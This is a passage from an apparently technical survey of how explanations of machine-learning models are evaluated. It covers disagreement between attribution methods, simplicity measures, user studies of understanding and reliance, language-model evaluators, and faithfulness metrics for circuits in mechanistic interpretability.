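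They did roughly no better than the random baseline on the third relation. If two models behave alike but their explanations name different top features, at most one model can be more sensitive to its own top feature than to the other's. Frequent violations therefore suggest that the explanations differ where the models do not. Spieker and colleagues conclude that such differences are often artefacts of the explanation method. The evidence is thin, because SHAP named different top features in only 10 to 12 per cent of model pairs, and all 16 housing models used gradient boosting.

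LIME's top features differed in 3 per cent of housing pairs and under 1 per cent of wine pairs. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one feature really dominates or LIME obscures differences between the models. They also caution that a violation doesn't necessarily mean the explanation failed. With SHAP, the cause may be the average baseline, which leaves little credit for a feature with an average value.

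Thackshanaramana compared more varied models on 24 datasets, using four tree-based model types and a linear one, logistic regression. He computed the rank correlation between the SHAP attributions of each pair of models, using only cases that all five models put in the same class. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

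In one example using census data on income, explanations of XGBoost, a tree-based model, consistently listed marital status, relationship and occupation as the main reasons for its predictions, while explanations of logistic regression listed years of education, sex and age. Only the logistic regression explanations would alert an auditor looking for sex discrimination.

Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model, but his design does not rule out other causes. He used TreeSHAP for the trees and a sampling method for logistic regression, so the explanation method changed along with the model. Two models can also predict the same class while giving quite different scores. He also retrained XGBoost with different random seeds and got a correlation of 1.000, which he takes to rule out variation from training. However, XGBoost makes no random choices under its default settings, so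 he may have compared identical models. The correlation fell below 0.5 in 34.4 per cent of comparisons between neural networks, whose training does involve chance.

He proposes averaging the correlations over all pairs of models to get a reliability score for each case. When the score from four models was above 0.7, their explanation agreed with a fifth model's 89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 34.1 per cent when it was below 0.5. He describes the score as a heuristic without formal guarantees. A low score means that the lender's choice of model largely determined the reasons in a refusal letter. That doesn't make the letter wrong, since the applicant needs the reasons of the model that refused her.

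### Agreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. All but one thought the values from different methods weren't directly comparable, so Krishna and colleagues built their measures from ranks and signs.

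Four of the measures look at the k features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign when ranking them:

- Feature agreement is the share of the k features that both lists contain.
- Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position.
- Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires both the same position and the same sign.

The other two compare the order of any chosen set of features. They are the ordinary rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, which is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

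Suppose one method gives salary, record, debt and age the attributions (0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1), and another gives them (0.4, −0.2, −0.5, 0.1). Ranked by absolute value, the order is salary, record, debt, age for the first method and debt, salary, record, age for the second.

| Measure | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | 0.50 | 0.67 |
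| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0 |

Over all four features, the rank correlation is 0.4 and the pairwise rank agreement is 0.67. A report that two methods "agree" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the measure and k.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants when explaining a neural network. The researchers computed exact Shapley values from all 128 subsets of features, so sampling error in SHAP doesn't explain the disagreement. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with twenty features. On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. The image results depended on whether the features were regions or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on regions,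 while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 on pixels.

Feature agreement scores on COMPAS can overstate how well explanations agree. The dataset has seven features and Krishna and colleagues set k to 5, so any two top-five sets share at least three features and the score can't fall below 0.6. Two random rankings would average 0.71 on feature agreement but only 0.14 on rank agreement. Part of the difference between the measures therefore comes from how they are defined, and an auditor should compare each score with its average for random rankings.

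In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network. Participants chose SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, often because of its theoretical basis, because its output matched their intuition, or because they considered it suited to tabular data. Fourteen participants had encountered disagreement in their own work. Seven of them resolved it by personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve it, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper reports that 86 per cent of responses, or 12 of these 14 people, relied on arbitrary rules or had no answer.

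*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), a more recent comparison, found less conflict. Most methods agreed closely on regression tasks for networks trained on relational databases. Two procedures for estimating Shapley values often agreed perfectly, especially on the top features, but disagreed on some tasks. Since both estimate the same quantity, at least one must have been inaccurate on those tasks.

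Most disagreements are harder to interpret because the methods compute different things. Sarpong and Commey consider a disagreement informative only if both methods treat missing features in the same way and use the same baseline, the same distribution of changes and, where relevant, the same path from the baseline to the input. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output number and divide the input into the same features. One-at-a-time removal and Shapley values meet these conditions on the loan model, so their disagreement about salary shows that the effect of a salary depends on whether the applicant has savings.

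Agreement needs the same scrutiny, because methods that share an assumption can make the same mistake. In the two income models that illustrated the impossibility theorem, SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree both times, yet an applicant can't learn from their agreement whether more income would help. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, the pairs of methods that agreed most consistently were also closely related, such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

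Developers can train a model so that explanation methods agree more about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement to the training objective, which lets the developer control how much the methods disagree. A high agreement score for such a model shows that the training worked, but an assurer would still have to test whether the explanations are faithful.

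## Simplicity and human understanding

An explanation can be faithful and stable but still too long or complicated for its reader to use. An evaluator can estimate this difficulty by computing the explanation's size, or can measure what people are able to do with the explanation. A computed score is only a proxy for human understanding, so its value depends on the results of experiments with people.

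### Computed measures of simplicity

Many simplicity metrics are counts, such as the number of features in a rationale, the number of conditions in a rule, or the depth of a decision tree and its number of leaves (the end points, each with its own output). These counts depend on how the model is written. Written as a tree that tests one feature at a time, the loan model has six leaves and a depth of three. If the lender merges salary and savings into a single feature, "has money", the same model has four leaves and a depth of two.

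Counting the features in an attribution treats a value of 0.001 like a value of 0.6. Entropy and the Gini index instead measure how far the attribution is concentrated on a few features. Both start from each feature's share of the total:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ|φⱼ|

Entropy is then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and the Gini index, with the d shares sorted from smallest (k = 1) to largest (k = d), is

G = 1 − 2 Σ pₖ (d − k + ½)/d

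A simpler attribution has a lower entropy and a higher Gini index. For the applicant with all three features, the results are:

| Attribution | Features counted | Entropy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time (0, 0, 0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Shapley (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 3 | 1.10 | 0 |

The attribution that omits salary and savings does better on all three metrics, even though losing both would lower the applicant's score by 0.6. An attribution that assigned all the importance to one randomly chosen feature would do just as well. A simplicity score is therefore of little use without a faithfulness score.

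For a feature with many possible values, such as income, an evaluator can also measure how sharply the model's response bends. One such measure of curvature is

∫ s″(x)² dx

where s(x) is the score at income x with the other features fixed, and s″ is the rate at which its slope changes. A straight line has a curvature of 0. Halving the income range over which the score climbs multiplies the curvature by eight, and a sudden jump has no finite curvature at all. Yet "the score rises by 0.6 at an income of 20,000" is easier to remember than most smooth curves, so curvature can rank responses in the wrong order for a human reader.

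### Predicting what the model will do

All these metrics are based on the assumption that people understand simpler explanations better. To test this, researchers usually measure understanding by simulatability, which is how well someone given the explanation can predict the model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the task. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a variant in which participants change a feature themselves to try to produce a different output.

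Participants may also learn to predict an explanation's approximation of the model, such as LIME's linear one, while misjudging the model itself. *Rules or Weights?* allows for comparing people's answers with either the approximation or the model. An assurer who wants to know whether people understand the deployed system should compare their answers with that system's outputs.

The result also depends on which changes the evaluator asks about. Suppose a reader of the loan explanation predicts each new score by subtracting the attributions of the removed features from 1.0. Over the seven possible removals, the reader makes five exact predictions with the one-at-a-time scores and three with the Shapley values. However, with the one-at-a-time scores, the reader would predict 1.0 for an applicant who lost both salary and savings, when her score would be 0.4. Predictions from the Shapley values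 are wrong more often but never by more than 0.3. The one-at-a-time scores therefore do better on a test that counts exact answers, while the Shapley values do better on a test that averages squared errors.

### Experiments with simpler models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested the assumption with 3,800 participants recruited online. The researchers preregistered the experiments, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed.

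The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that had no model. After ten practice apartments, the groups with a model worked through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were clearly the best at predicting its output. The test statistic implies that they beat the average of the other groups by about 0.9 standard deviations. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even compared with those who saw none. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this last result only in a later analysis they had not preregistered, but the second experiment had the same pattern.

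Being better at predicting the model's output did not lead people to make better decisions. On ordinary apartments, they would have been more accurate if they had adopted the model's predictions. Yet those who saw the simple model's coefficients followed their model's predictions no more closely than those given the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. They reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant in a repeat of the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

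Seeing the model's coefficients also made people worse at correcting one kind of mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated figure than those who did not. The effect was modest, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

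It disappeared in the third experiment, where 1,000 participants priced every apartment themselves before they encountered the model. This experiment also measured the weight of advice:

WOA = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ is their final estimate, and m is the model's prediction. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one.

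Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, participants who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the model's mistaken prediction, by about 0.35 standard deviations. With the warning, there was no significant difference between those who saw the coefficients and those who didn't.

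The experiments support the assumption for predicting the model's output, but they do not support it for the decisions people make with the model. The evidence on mistakes is narrow despite the number of participants, because it comes from a few apartments that all had too many bathrooms. The participants were also laypeople. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual apartments by reading the model's coefficients, which let them anticipate where it would go wrong. An auditor looking for faults may therefore benefit from the same details that distract someone pricing an apartment.

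### Experiments with explanations

Researchers can test whether a separate explanation helps people predict the output of a model too complex to show directly. For *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected 2,166 predictions in 39 tests from students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000.

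In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test cases because some explanations reveal the output, such as LIME's, which include a predicted probability. They also chose cases so that the model was right on half of them, since participants could otherwise do well by guessing the true answer. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the output for an edited case before and after seeing an explanation of the original.

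They compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a rule under which the output rarely changes, Prototype shows a similar typical case, Decision Boundary shows edits that would reverse the output, and Composite combines all four kinds of explanation. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the margin of a 95 per cent confidence interval. The columns for census data and reviews split the responses by dataset, and the last two columns split the same responses by type of test.

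| Method | Census data | Reviews | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 1.7 ± 10.1 | 3.7 ± 9.7 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 0.3 ± 10.3 | 3.8 ± 11.1 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

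Only LIME on census data and Prototype in counterfactual tests produced statistically significant improvements. With twenty comparisons at the 5 per cent level, about one would reach significance by chance even if no explanation helped. Prototype is also a separate model that explains its own outputs, so people may have found that model easier to predict. The intervals are wide, so the other methods may have helped too. For instance, LIME's result on reviews is compatible with anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11.

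Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone. However, participants in the forward test also studied the same examples a second time, and no group restudied them without explanations, so practice may account for some of the change.

One test item shows how a correct explanation can fail to help. Anchor explained a positive prediction by the word "bittersweet", and the edited review replaced that word with "teary". Anchor's rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave participants no information about the edited review.

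### Reliance on right and wrong advice

People often use explanations to decide whether to accept a system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Measuring either requires knowing what the person would have decided alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore compares the final decision with one made before the advice, and excludes cases where the first decision and the advice agree, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI.

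Suppose a loan officer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, then sees an AI's advice and can change her mind. They agree on 62 cases, of which 56 are right and 6 wrong. The table gives invented results for the other 38.

| First decision and advice | Cases | Follows AI, no explanation | Follows AI, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer right, AI wrong | 14 | 4 | 12 |
| Officer wrong, AI right | 24 | 12 | 20 |

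Without explanations, she makes 56 + 10 + 12 = 78 correct decisions. With them, she makes 56 + 2 + 20 = 78. Her agreement with the AI rises from 78 to 94 per cent while her accuracy stays the same, because the explanations persuade her as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right. An evaluator needs both measures, since agreement alone would make the explanations look successful and accuracy alone would hide the change in her behaviour.

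*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found a similar pattern in a user study. Participants who considered the explanations more useful were more likely to adopt correct advice, but also less likely to keep a correct decision when the advice was wrong, and the two tendencies cancelled out. The problem also occurs with other kinds of AI assistance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people an AI's top two answers to 122 difficult items improved their accuracy on the 46 items the AI had got right, but did not meaningfully improve it on the other 76.

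Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Interventions such as explanations had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six. Almost all the studies tested novices, and 20 used a procedure with more than one step, such as asking for a decision before and after the advice, which may itself change behaviour. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people a model's coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting its errors when they gave their own estimates first. People in these studies may therefore rely on advice more appropriately than they would in an office where it appears immediately.

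A larger body of evidence concerns accuracy. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People given AI advice with an explanation did better on average than people given no advice, in comparisons covering 4,589 participants. The gain over AI advice without an explanation was small, in comparisons covering 7,706 participants. The second comparison is the relevant one for judging an explanation, because the first also includes the benefit of the advice. Haag also found larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias, so even the small average gain may be too high. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

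### Satisfaction and trust

Questionnaires are easier to run than prediction tests. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) develops a widely applicable scale for explanation satisfaction, defined as how far users feel they understand the system. Respondents rate statements such as "I understand this explanation of how the software works" and say whether the explanation has enough detail, seems complete and helps them judge when to trust the system.

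In one of three checks of the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each of nine statements was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. On a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means half the raters endorsed a statement, average agreement was between 0.43 and 0.60, depending on the raters' background. The lower figure is below the minimum of 0.50 that the paper cites, though Hoffman and colleagues consider it reasonably high for a sample of this size. They dropped one statement, about irrelevant details, because many raters found it confusing.

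Their second check was Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether answers to different statements rise and fall together. For k statements it is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

They report an alpha of 0.86, which is high. But the only answers the paper has described by that point are the researchers' judgements of relevance, and consistency among those would not show that users' ratings are consistent. A high alpha also doesn't show what the statements measure, because eight differently worded questions about whether someone liked an explanation would also produce a high alpha.

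Finally, eight volunteers rated explanations that experts had written to be good and others that the researchers had written to be bad, with sparse or incorrect content. The averages were 42.75 and 30.00, a large difference, but with so few people it narrowly missed significance (p < 0.08). The printed test statistic of 0.455 doesn't match that probability, but 4.55 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The evidence seems too weak to support Hoffman and colleagues' conclusion that the scale is valid. The test also used deliberately poor explanations, whereas an assurer has to detect explanations that are convincing but wrong.

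Hase and Bansal's participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for the output. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in predictive accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on census data. Ratings may therefore be only modestly related to usefulness, or not at all. On the census data, composite explanations received some of the highest ratings but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

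Trust ratings are also hard to interpret because more trust is not always better. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95 per cent interval 0.174 to 0.218), or about 4 per cent shared variance. Most of the studies measured trust by questionnaire. A good explanation of an unreliable system should reduce trust in it, so an average correlation across systems cannot show whether people trusted the reliable ones.

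### Enough people and enough cases

User studies need large samples because people differ and so do the cases they judge. If P participants all judge the same C cases, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly

Var = σ²(people)/P + σ²(cases)/C + σ²(remainder)/(P × C)

where each σ² is the variance from one source. Adding participants shrinks the first and last terms but leaves the middle one alone. Suppose an explanation's benefit varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the study uses 16 cases. The standard error can't fall below 20/√16 = 5 points, even with a million participants. A 95 per cent interval for the benefit on other cases would extend at least 10 points either way.

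Repeated answers from the same person carry less information than answers from different people. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in accuracy between one group at 70 per cent and another at 75 per cent, a study needs about 1,250 independent answers per group. If each person gives 16 answers, and any two of that person's answers have a correlation of 0.1, the study needs 1 + 15 × 0.1 = 2.5 times as many answers. That means about 195 people per group, compared with 78 if all the answers were independent.

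Hase and Bansal repeatedly resampled participants and cases to account for variation in both, which contributes to their wide intervals. They had fewer than four tests on average for each combination of method and dataset. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues sized their first experiment to detect a $50,000 difference in how far people departed from the model. Their statistical models allowed for differences between participants. They also showed everyone the same apartments to make comparisons between groups more precise, but this leaves open how far the results apply to other apartments.

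### Computed scores and human performance

Two studies of image classifiers suggest that faithfulness scores poorly predict how much explanations help people, so evaluators may not be able to rely on these scores to run fewer user studies. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) found a weak relationship between automatic scores for heatmaps and the accuracy of people who classified images with the heatmaps' help. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion about how well attributions teach people to predict a classifier's output.

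The results on tabular data are also inconsistent. LIME had the lowest Faithfulness Estimate in Pereira and colleagues' benchmark, yet it was the only method that clearly improved people's predictions on Hase and Bansal's census data. The two studies used different datasets, models and rival methods, so this is only suggestive. It is still plausible, because a person may learn a useful rule of thumb from an attribution that poorly predicts the effects of removing features.

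Reliably estimating the relationship between faithfulness scores and human scores takes many explanation methods as well as many people. If a study calculates one score of each kind per method, its sample size is the number of methods. With five methods, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so such a study could easily miss a moderate relationship.

### Language models in place of people

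Some researchers replace the human predictor with software. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trains an algorithm to do the participant's task using the same explanations, then checks whether the algorithm performs relatively well with the explanations that help people. For forward simulation, the paper compares the algorithm's results with Hase and Bansal's human results.

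A language model can do the task from written explanations without special training. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a benchmark on Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. They trained three game-playing models with different goals: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. In 41 scenarios, a system explains why a player acted as it did, what it plans to do or when it would act differently. The evaluation has three steps:

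1. A language model reads the explanation and derives five testable predictions, each consisting of a claim, an edit to the game situation and the action the player should then take.
2. The software makes each edit and runs the player.
3. The score is the share of predictions that match the player's actual action.

The evaluator doesn't judge whether its own predictions are right. FAX, an explanation system by Kim and colleagues, tests the claims in a draft by editing the situation and running the player, then removes the claims that fail. It scored 0.46, and the best rival system scored 0.20. When Kim and colleagues replaced the tests with a general instruction to reflect on the draft, the score was 0.18. Ratings of fluency and relevance were close to the maximum for every system that used a language model, so they could not be used to identify the wrong explanations.

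FAX leads partly because both it and the benchmark edit the situation and run the player. Feature Ablation had a similar advantage on Faithfulness Estimate. When an explanation reports edits FAX has already tried, the evaluator can also make easy predictions from it. In their separate tests on tabular data, Kim and colleagues gave less credit for predictions that merely repeated such edits, but they describe no such adjustment for Crafter. They acknowledge that the tests differ for each explanation and may be easier for one that makes a few simple claims.

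The tabular tests exposed another weakness. On well-known data about diabetes, credit and criminal defendants, a language model that never consulted the classifier wrote explanations that scored 0.74, while FAX scored 0.70 and chance was 0.5. The language model could apparently use general knowledge to guess how such classifiers behave. Kim and colleagues then removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it. The language model's explanations dropped to 0.60 according to the paper's table, or 0.68 according to its text, while FAX scored 0.71.

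The benchmark had no human participants, so it can't establish how well people would understand these explanations. The scores also depend on the evaluator. When a smaller language model from the same family was the evaluator, FAX still came first, but its score fell to 0.28, and a measure of agreement between the two evaluators was only 0.46. If two related language models differ this much, an assurer has little reason to treat either one's score as an estimate of human accuracy.

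A language model's correct prediction shows that the explanation, perhaps together with background knowledge, contains enough information to make that prediction. A person might still overlook the information, as participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study overlooked the surplus bathrooms. Running the language model a thousand times would not help, because the results would vary like one respondent's repeated answers rather than the answers of a thousand people. To check whether the language model can stand in for people, an evaluator would have to give both the same explanations and edited cases, and see whether the explanations that improve the model's predictions also improve people's. Even without this check, a lender could use a language model to discard draft refusal letters from which the model can't work out the effect of a correction, and then test the remaining drafts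 on applicants.

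## Scoring explanations of a network's internal parts

An attribution relates a model's output to its input, while mechanistic interpretability explains the output by the parts of the network that produced it. Some developers now cite mechanistic explanations in their safety reports. As with attributions, the right explanation is usually unknown, so researchers remove parts of the network and measure what changes.

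Researchers treat the network as a graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads, which move information between the words of a text in a language model. Its edges carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a subset of these nodes or edges said to carry out one behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers run the network with everything outside it switched off, replacing each component's value as they would an input feature's. They can replace it with zero (zero ablation), the component's average output over some reference texts (mean ablation), or its output on another text that calls for a different answer (resample ablation). Zeros in particular can put the network in a state it never normally reaches, which is also the problem with unfamiliar inputs.

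### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They scored the behaviour by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. The full model's average score is 3.56, and it gives the right name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. The circuit they found for this task uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others suppress the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

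They proposed three criteria for a circuit. F(C) is the circuit's average score, F(M) is the full model's, and C∖K is the circuit with the components in K also switched off.

- Faithfulness requires a small |F(M) − F(C)|.
- Completeness requires a small |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| for every set K of the circuit's components.
- Minimality requires that, for every component v in the circuit, some set K makes |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| large.

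The loan model shows that a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If the model's three features are the components, the circuit {salary, record} gives the full score of 1.0, so it is perfectly faithful. Switching off salary lowers the circuit's score to 0.4 but leaves the full model's at 1.0, because the full model can use savings instead. The circuit is incomplete by that difference of 0.6. Adding savings makes it complete. Savings also pass the minimality test, because removing them when salary is already off lowers the score by 0.6.

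GPT-2 has the same kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers, the score fell by only 5 per cent because backup heads replaced them. Their circuit scored 0.46 below the full model, or 87 per cent of its score. The circuit seemed complete when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, nearly as large as the full model's original score. The circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, so a claim of completeness depends on how well the search finds the worst ones. Every head passed the minimality test, although some changed the score by little more than 1 per cent.

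Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model works by detecting repeated names, adding a sentence that repeats the right name should make it choose the wrong one more often. With that sentence added, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the added sentence repeated the wrong name. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

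Many later studies report faithfulness as a normalised score:

(circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Here "empty" is the score with every component switched off. Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and the circuit scores 3.4. If the empty score is 0, the result is 3.4/4.0 = 85 per cent. If another way of switching components off gives an empty score of 1.0, the result is (3.4 − 1.0)/(4.0 − 1.0) = 80 per cent. In practice the circuit's score would probably change too, because its components would receive different signals from the parts outside it.

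### How the switching-off method changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had switched components off in the same way. They then retested the GPT-2 circuit, changing one choice at a time:

- Replacing the signal on individual edges, instead of a head's whole output, gave substantially higher scores. With the circuit's own word positions, the median was well over 100 per cent.
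- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Switching components off at every word position, including those where the circuit is supposed to use them, lowered the scores.
- Averaging over more reference texts raised the scores.

The results also depend on whether the evaluator averages the scores before or after dividing the circuit's score by the full model's. Suppose the full model scores 5.0 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, while the circuit scores 4.5 and 0.6. Both average 2.55, so the ratio of the averages is 100 per cent. But the separate ratios are 90 and 600 per cent, which average 345 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the separate ratios also gave a higher result on the real circuit, where some single sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent.

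A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays shows how much the choice of replacement signals can affect scores. There are three possible answers, so guessing gives 33 per cent, and the fully switched-off network scores roughly the same under mean ablation. Under resample ablation, the replacement signals come from an athlete in a different sport and push the network towards a wrong answer. The switched-off network and the circuit then both score 0. The researchers who found the circuit only wanted to locate where recall happens, so this result doesn't refute their work.

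Miller and colleagues conclude that the method used to switch off parts of a network partly defines the task. Zero ablation also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include whatever supplies it. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. They confirmed this on a small network compiled from a known program. One edge carried only information about word positions, which zero ablation removes and resample ablation preserves, so the edge belongs to the correct circuit only under zero ablation. A faithfulness score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the ablation method, just as a Shapley value can't be interpreted without knowing its baseline.

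### A benchmark for circuit-finding methods

A single score also depends on the circuit's size, since the whole network is always perfectly faithful. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore measure the normalised score f at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's edges to all of them. With k as the share of edges kept, they report two areas:

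CPR = ∫ f(k) dk  
CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that make the right answer less likely, as a few heads in GPT-2 do. A very high CPR therefore suggests that the circuit does not behave like the full model.

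The table gives results for the name task on two models. The last column comes from a network trained to use a known circuit, and shows how often a method ranks a randomly chosen edge of that circuit above an edge outside it, so 0.5 is chance. Exact patching replaces the signal on one edge at a time and measures the effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the same effects from gradients, and the EAP-IG versions average the gradients over several steps between two inputs.

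| Method | GPT-2, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CMD | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| EAP, resample ablation | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Across all tasks and models, random circuits had a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75, while EAP-IG on inputs, the best method overall, had 0.00 to 0.22. The scores for random circuits are about what one would expect from circuits that do nothing. If f stays at 0 until half the edges are present, then rises linearly to 1 when all are present, the area is about 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

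CMD is much less informative about small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to read, because sizes up to 1 per cent cover only a hundredth of the range. A method whose 1 per cent circuits recovered nothing and whose 2 per cent circuits recovered everything would have a CMD of about 0.014.

The methods also rank differently in the last column of the table. With mean ablation instead of resample ablation, EAP scores much worse on CMD but slightly better at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues expected resample ablation to do well on CMD because the benchmark switches components off that way. The known circuit comes from only one network, but the difference in rankings is a reason not to treat a low CMD as proof that a method found the right edges. Exact patching did worse than chance at finding the known circuit, perhaps because its long running time limited it to fewer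 examples, or because the effects of removing edges one at a time don't predict the effect of removing many together.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight further methods from three teams. Averaging the edge scores of several methods gave a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2's name task, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG on inputs. Another team resampled the data and discarded edges whose effect changed sign. This matched or slightly improved on EAP-IG's CMD in most cases, but did worse on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, where its CMD was 0.45 and EAP-IG's was 0.14.

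### Testing circuits against random ones

Beating an average random circuit is a low bar. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the properties of an ideal circuit into three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is switched off, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's.
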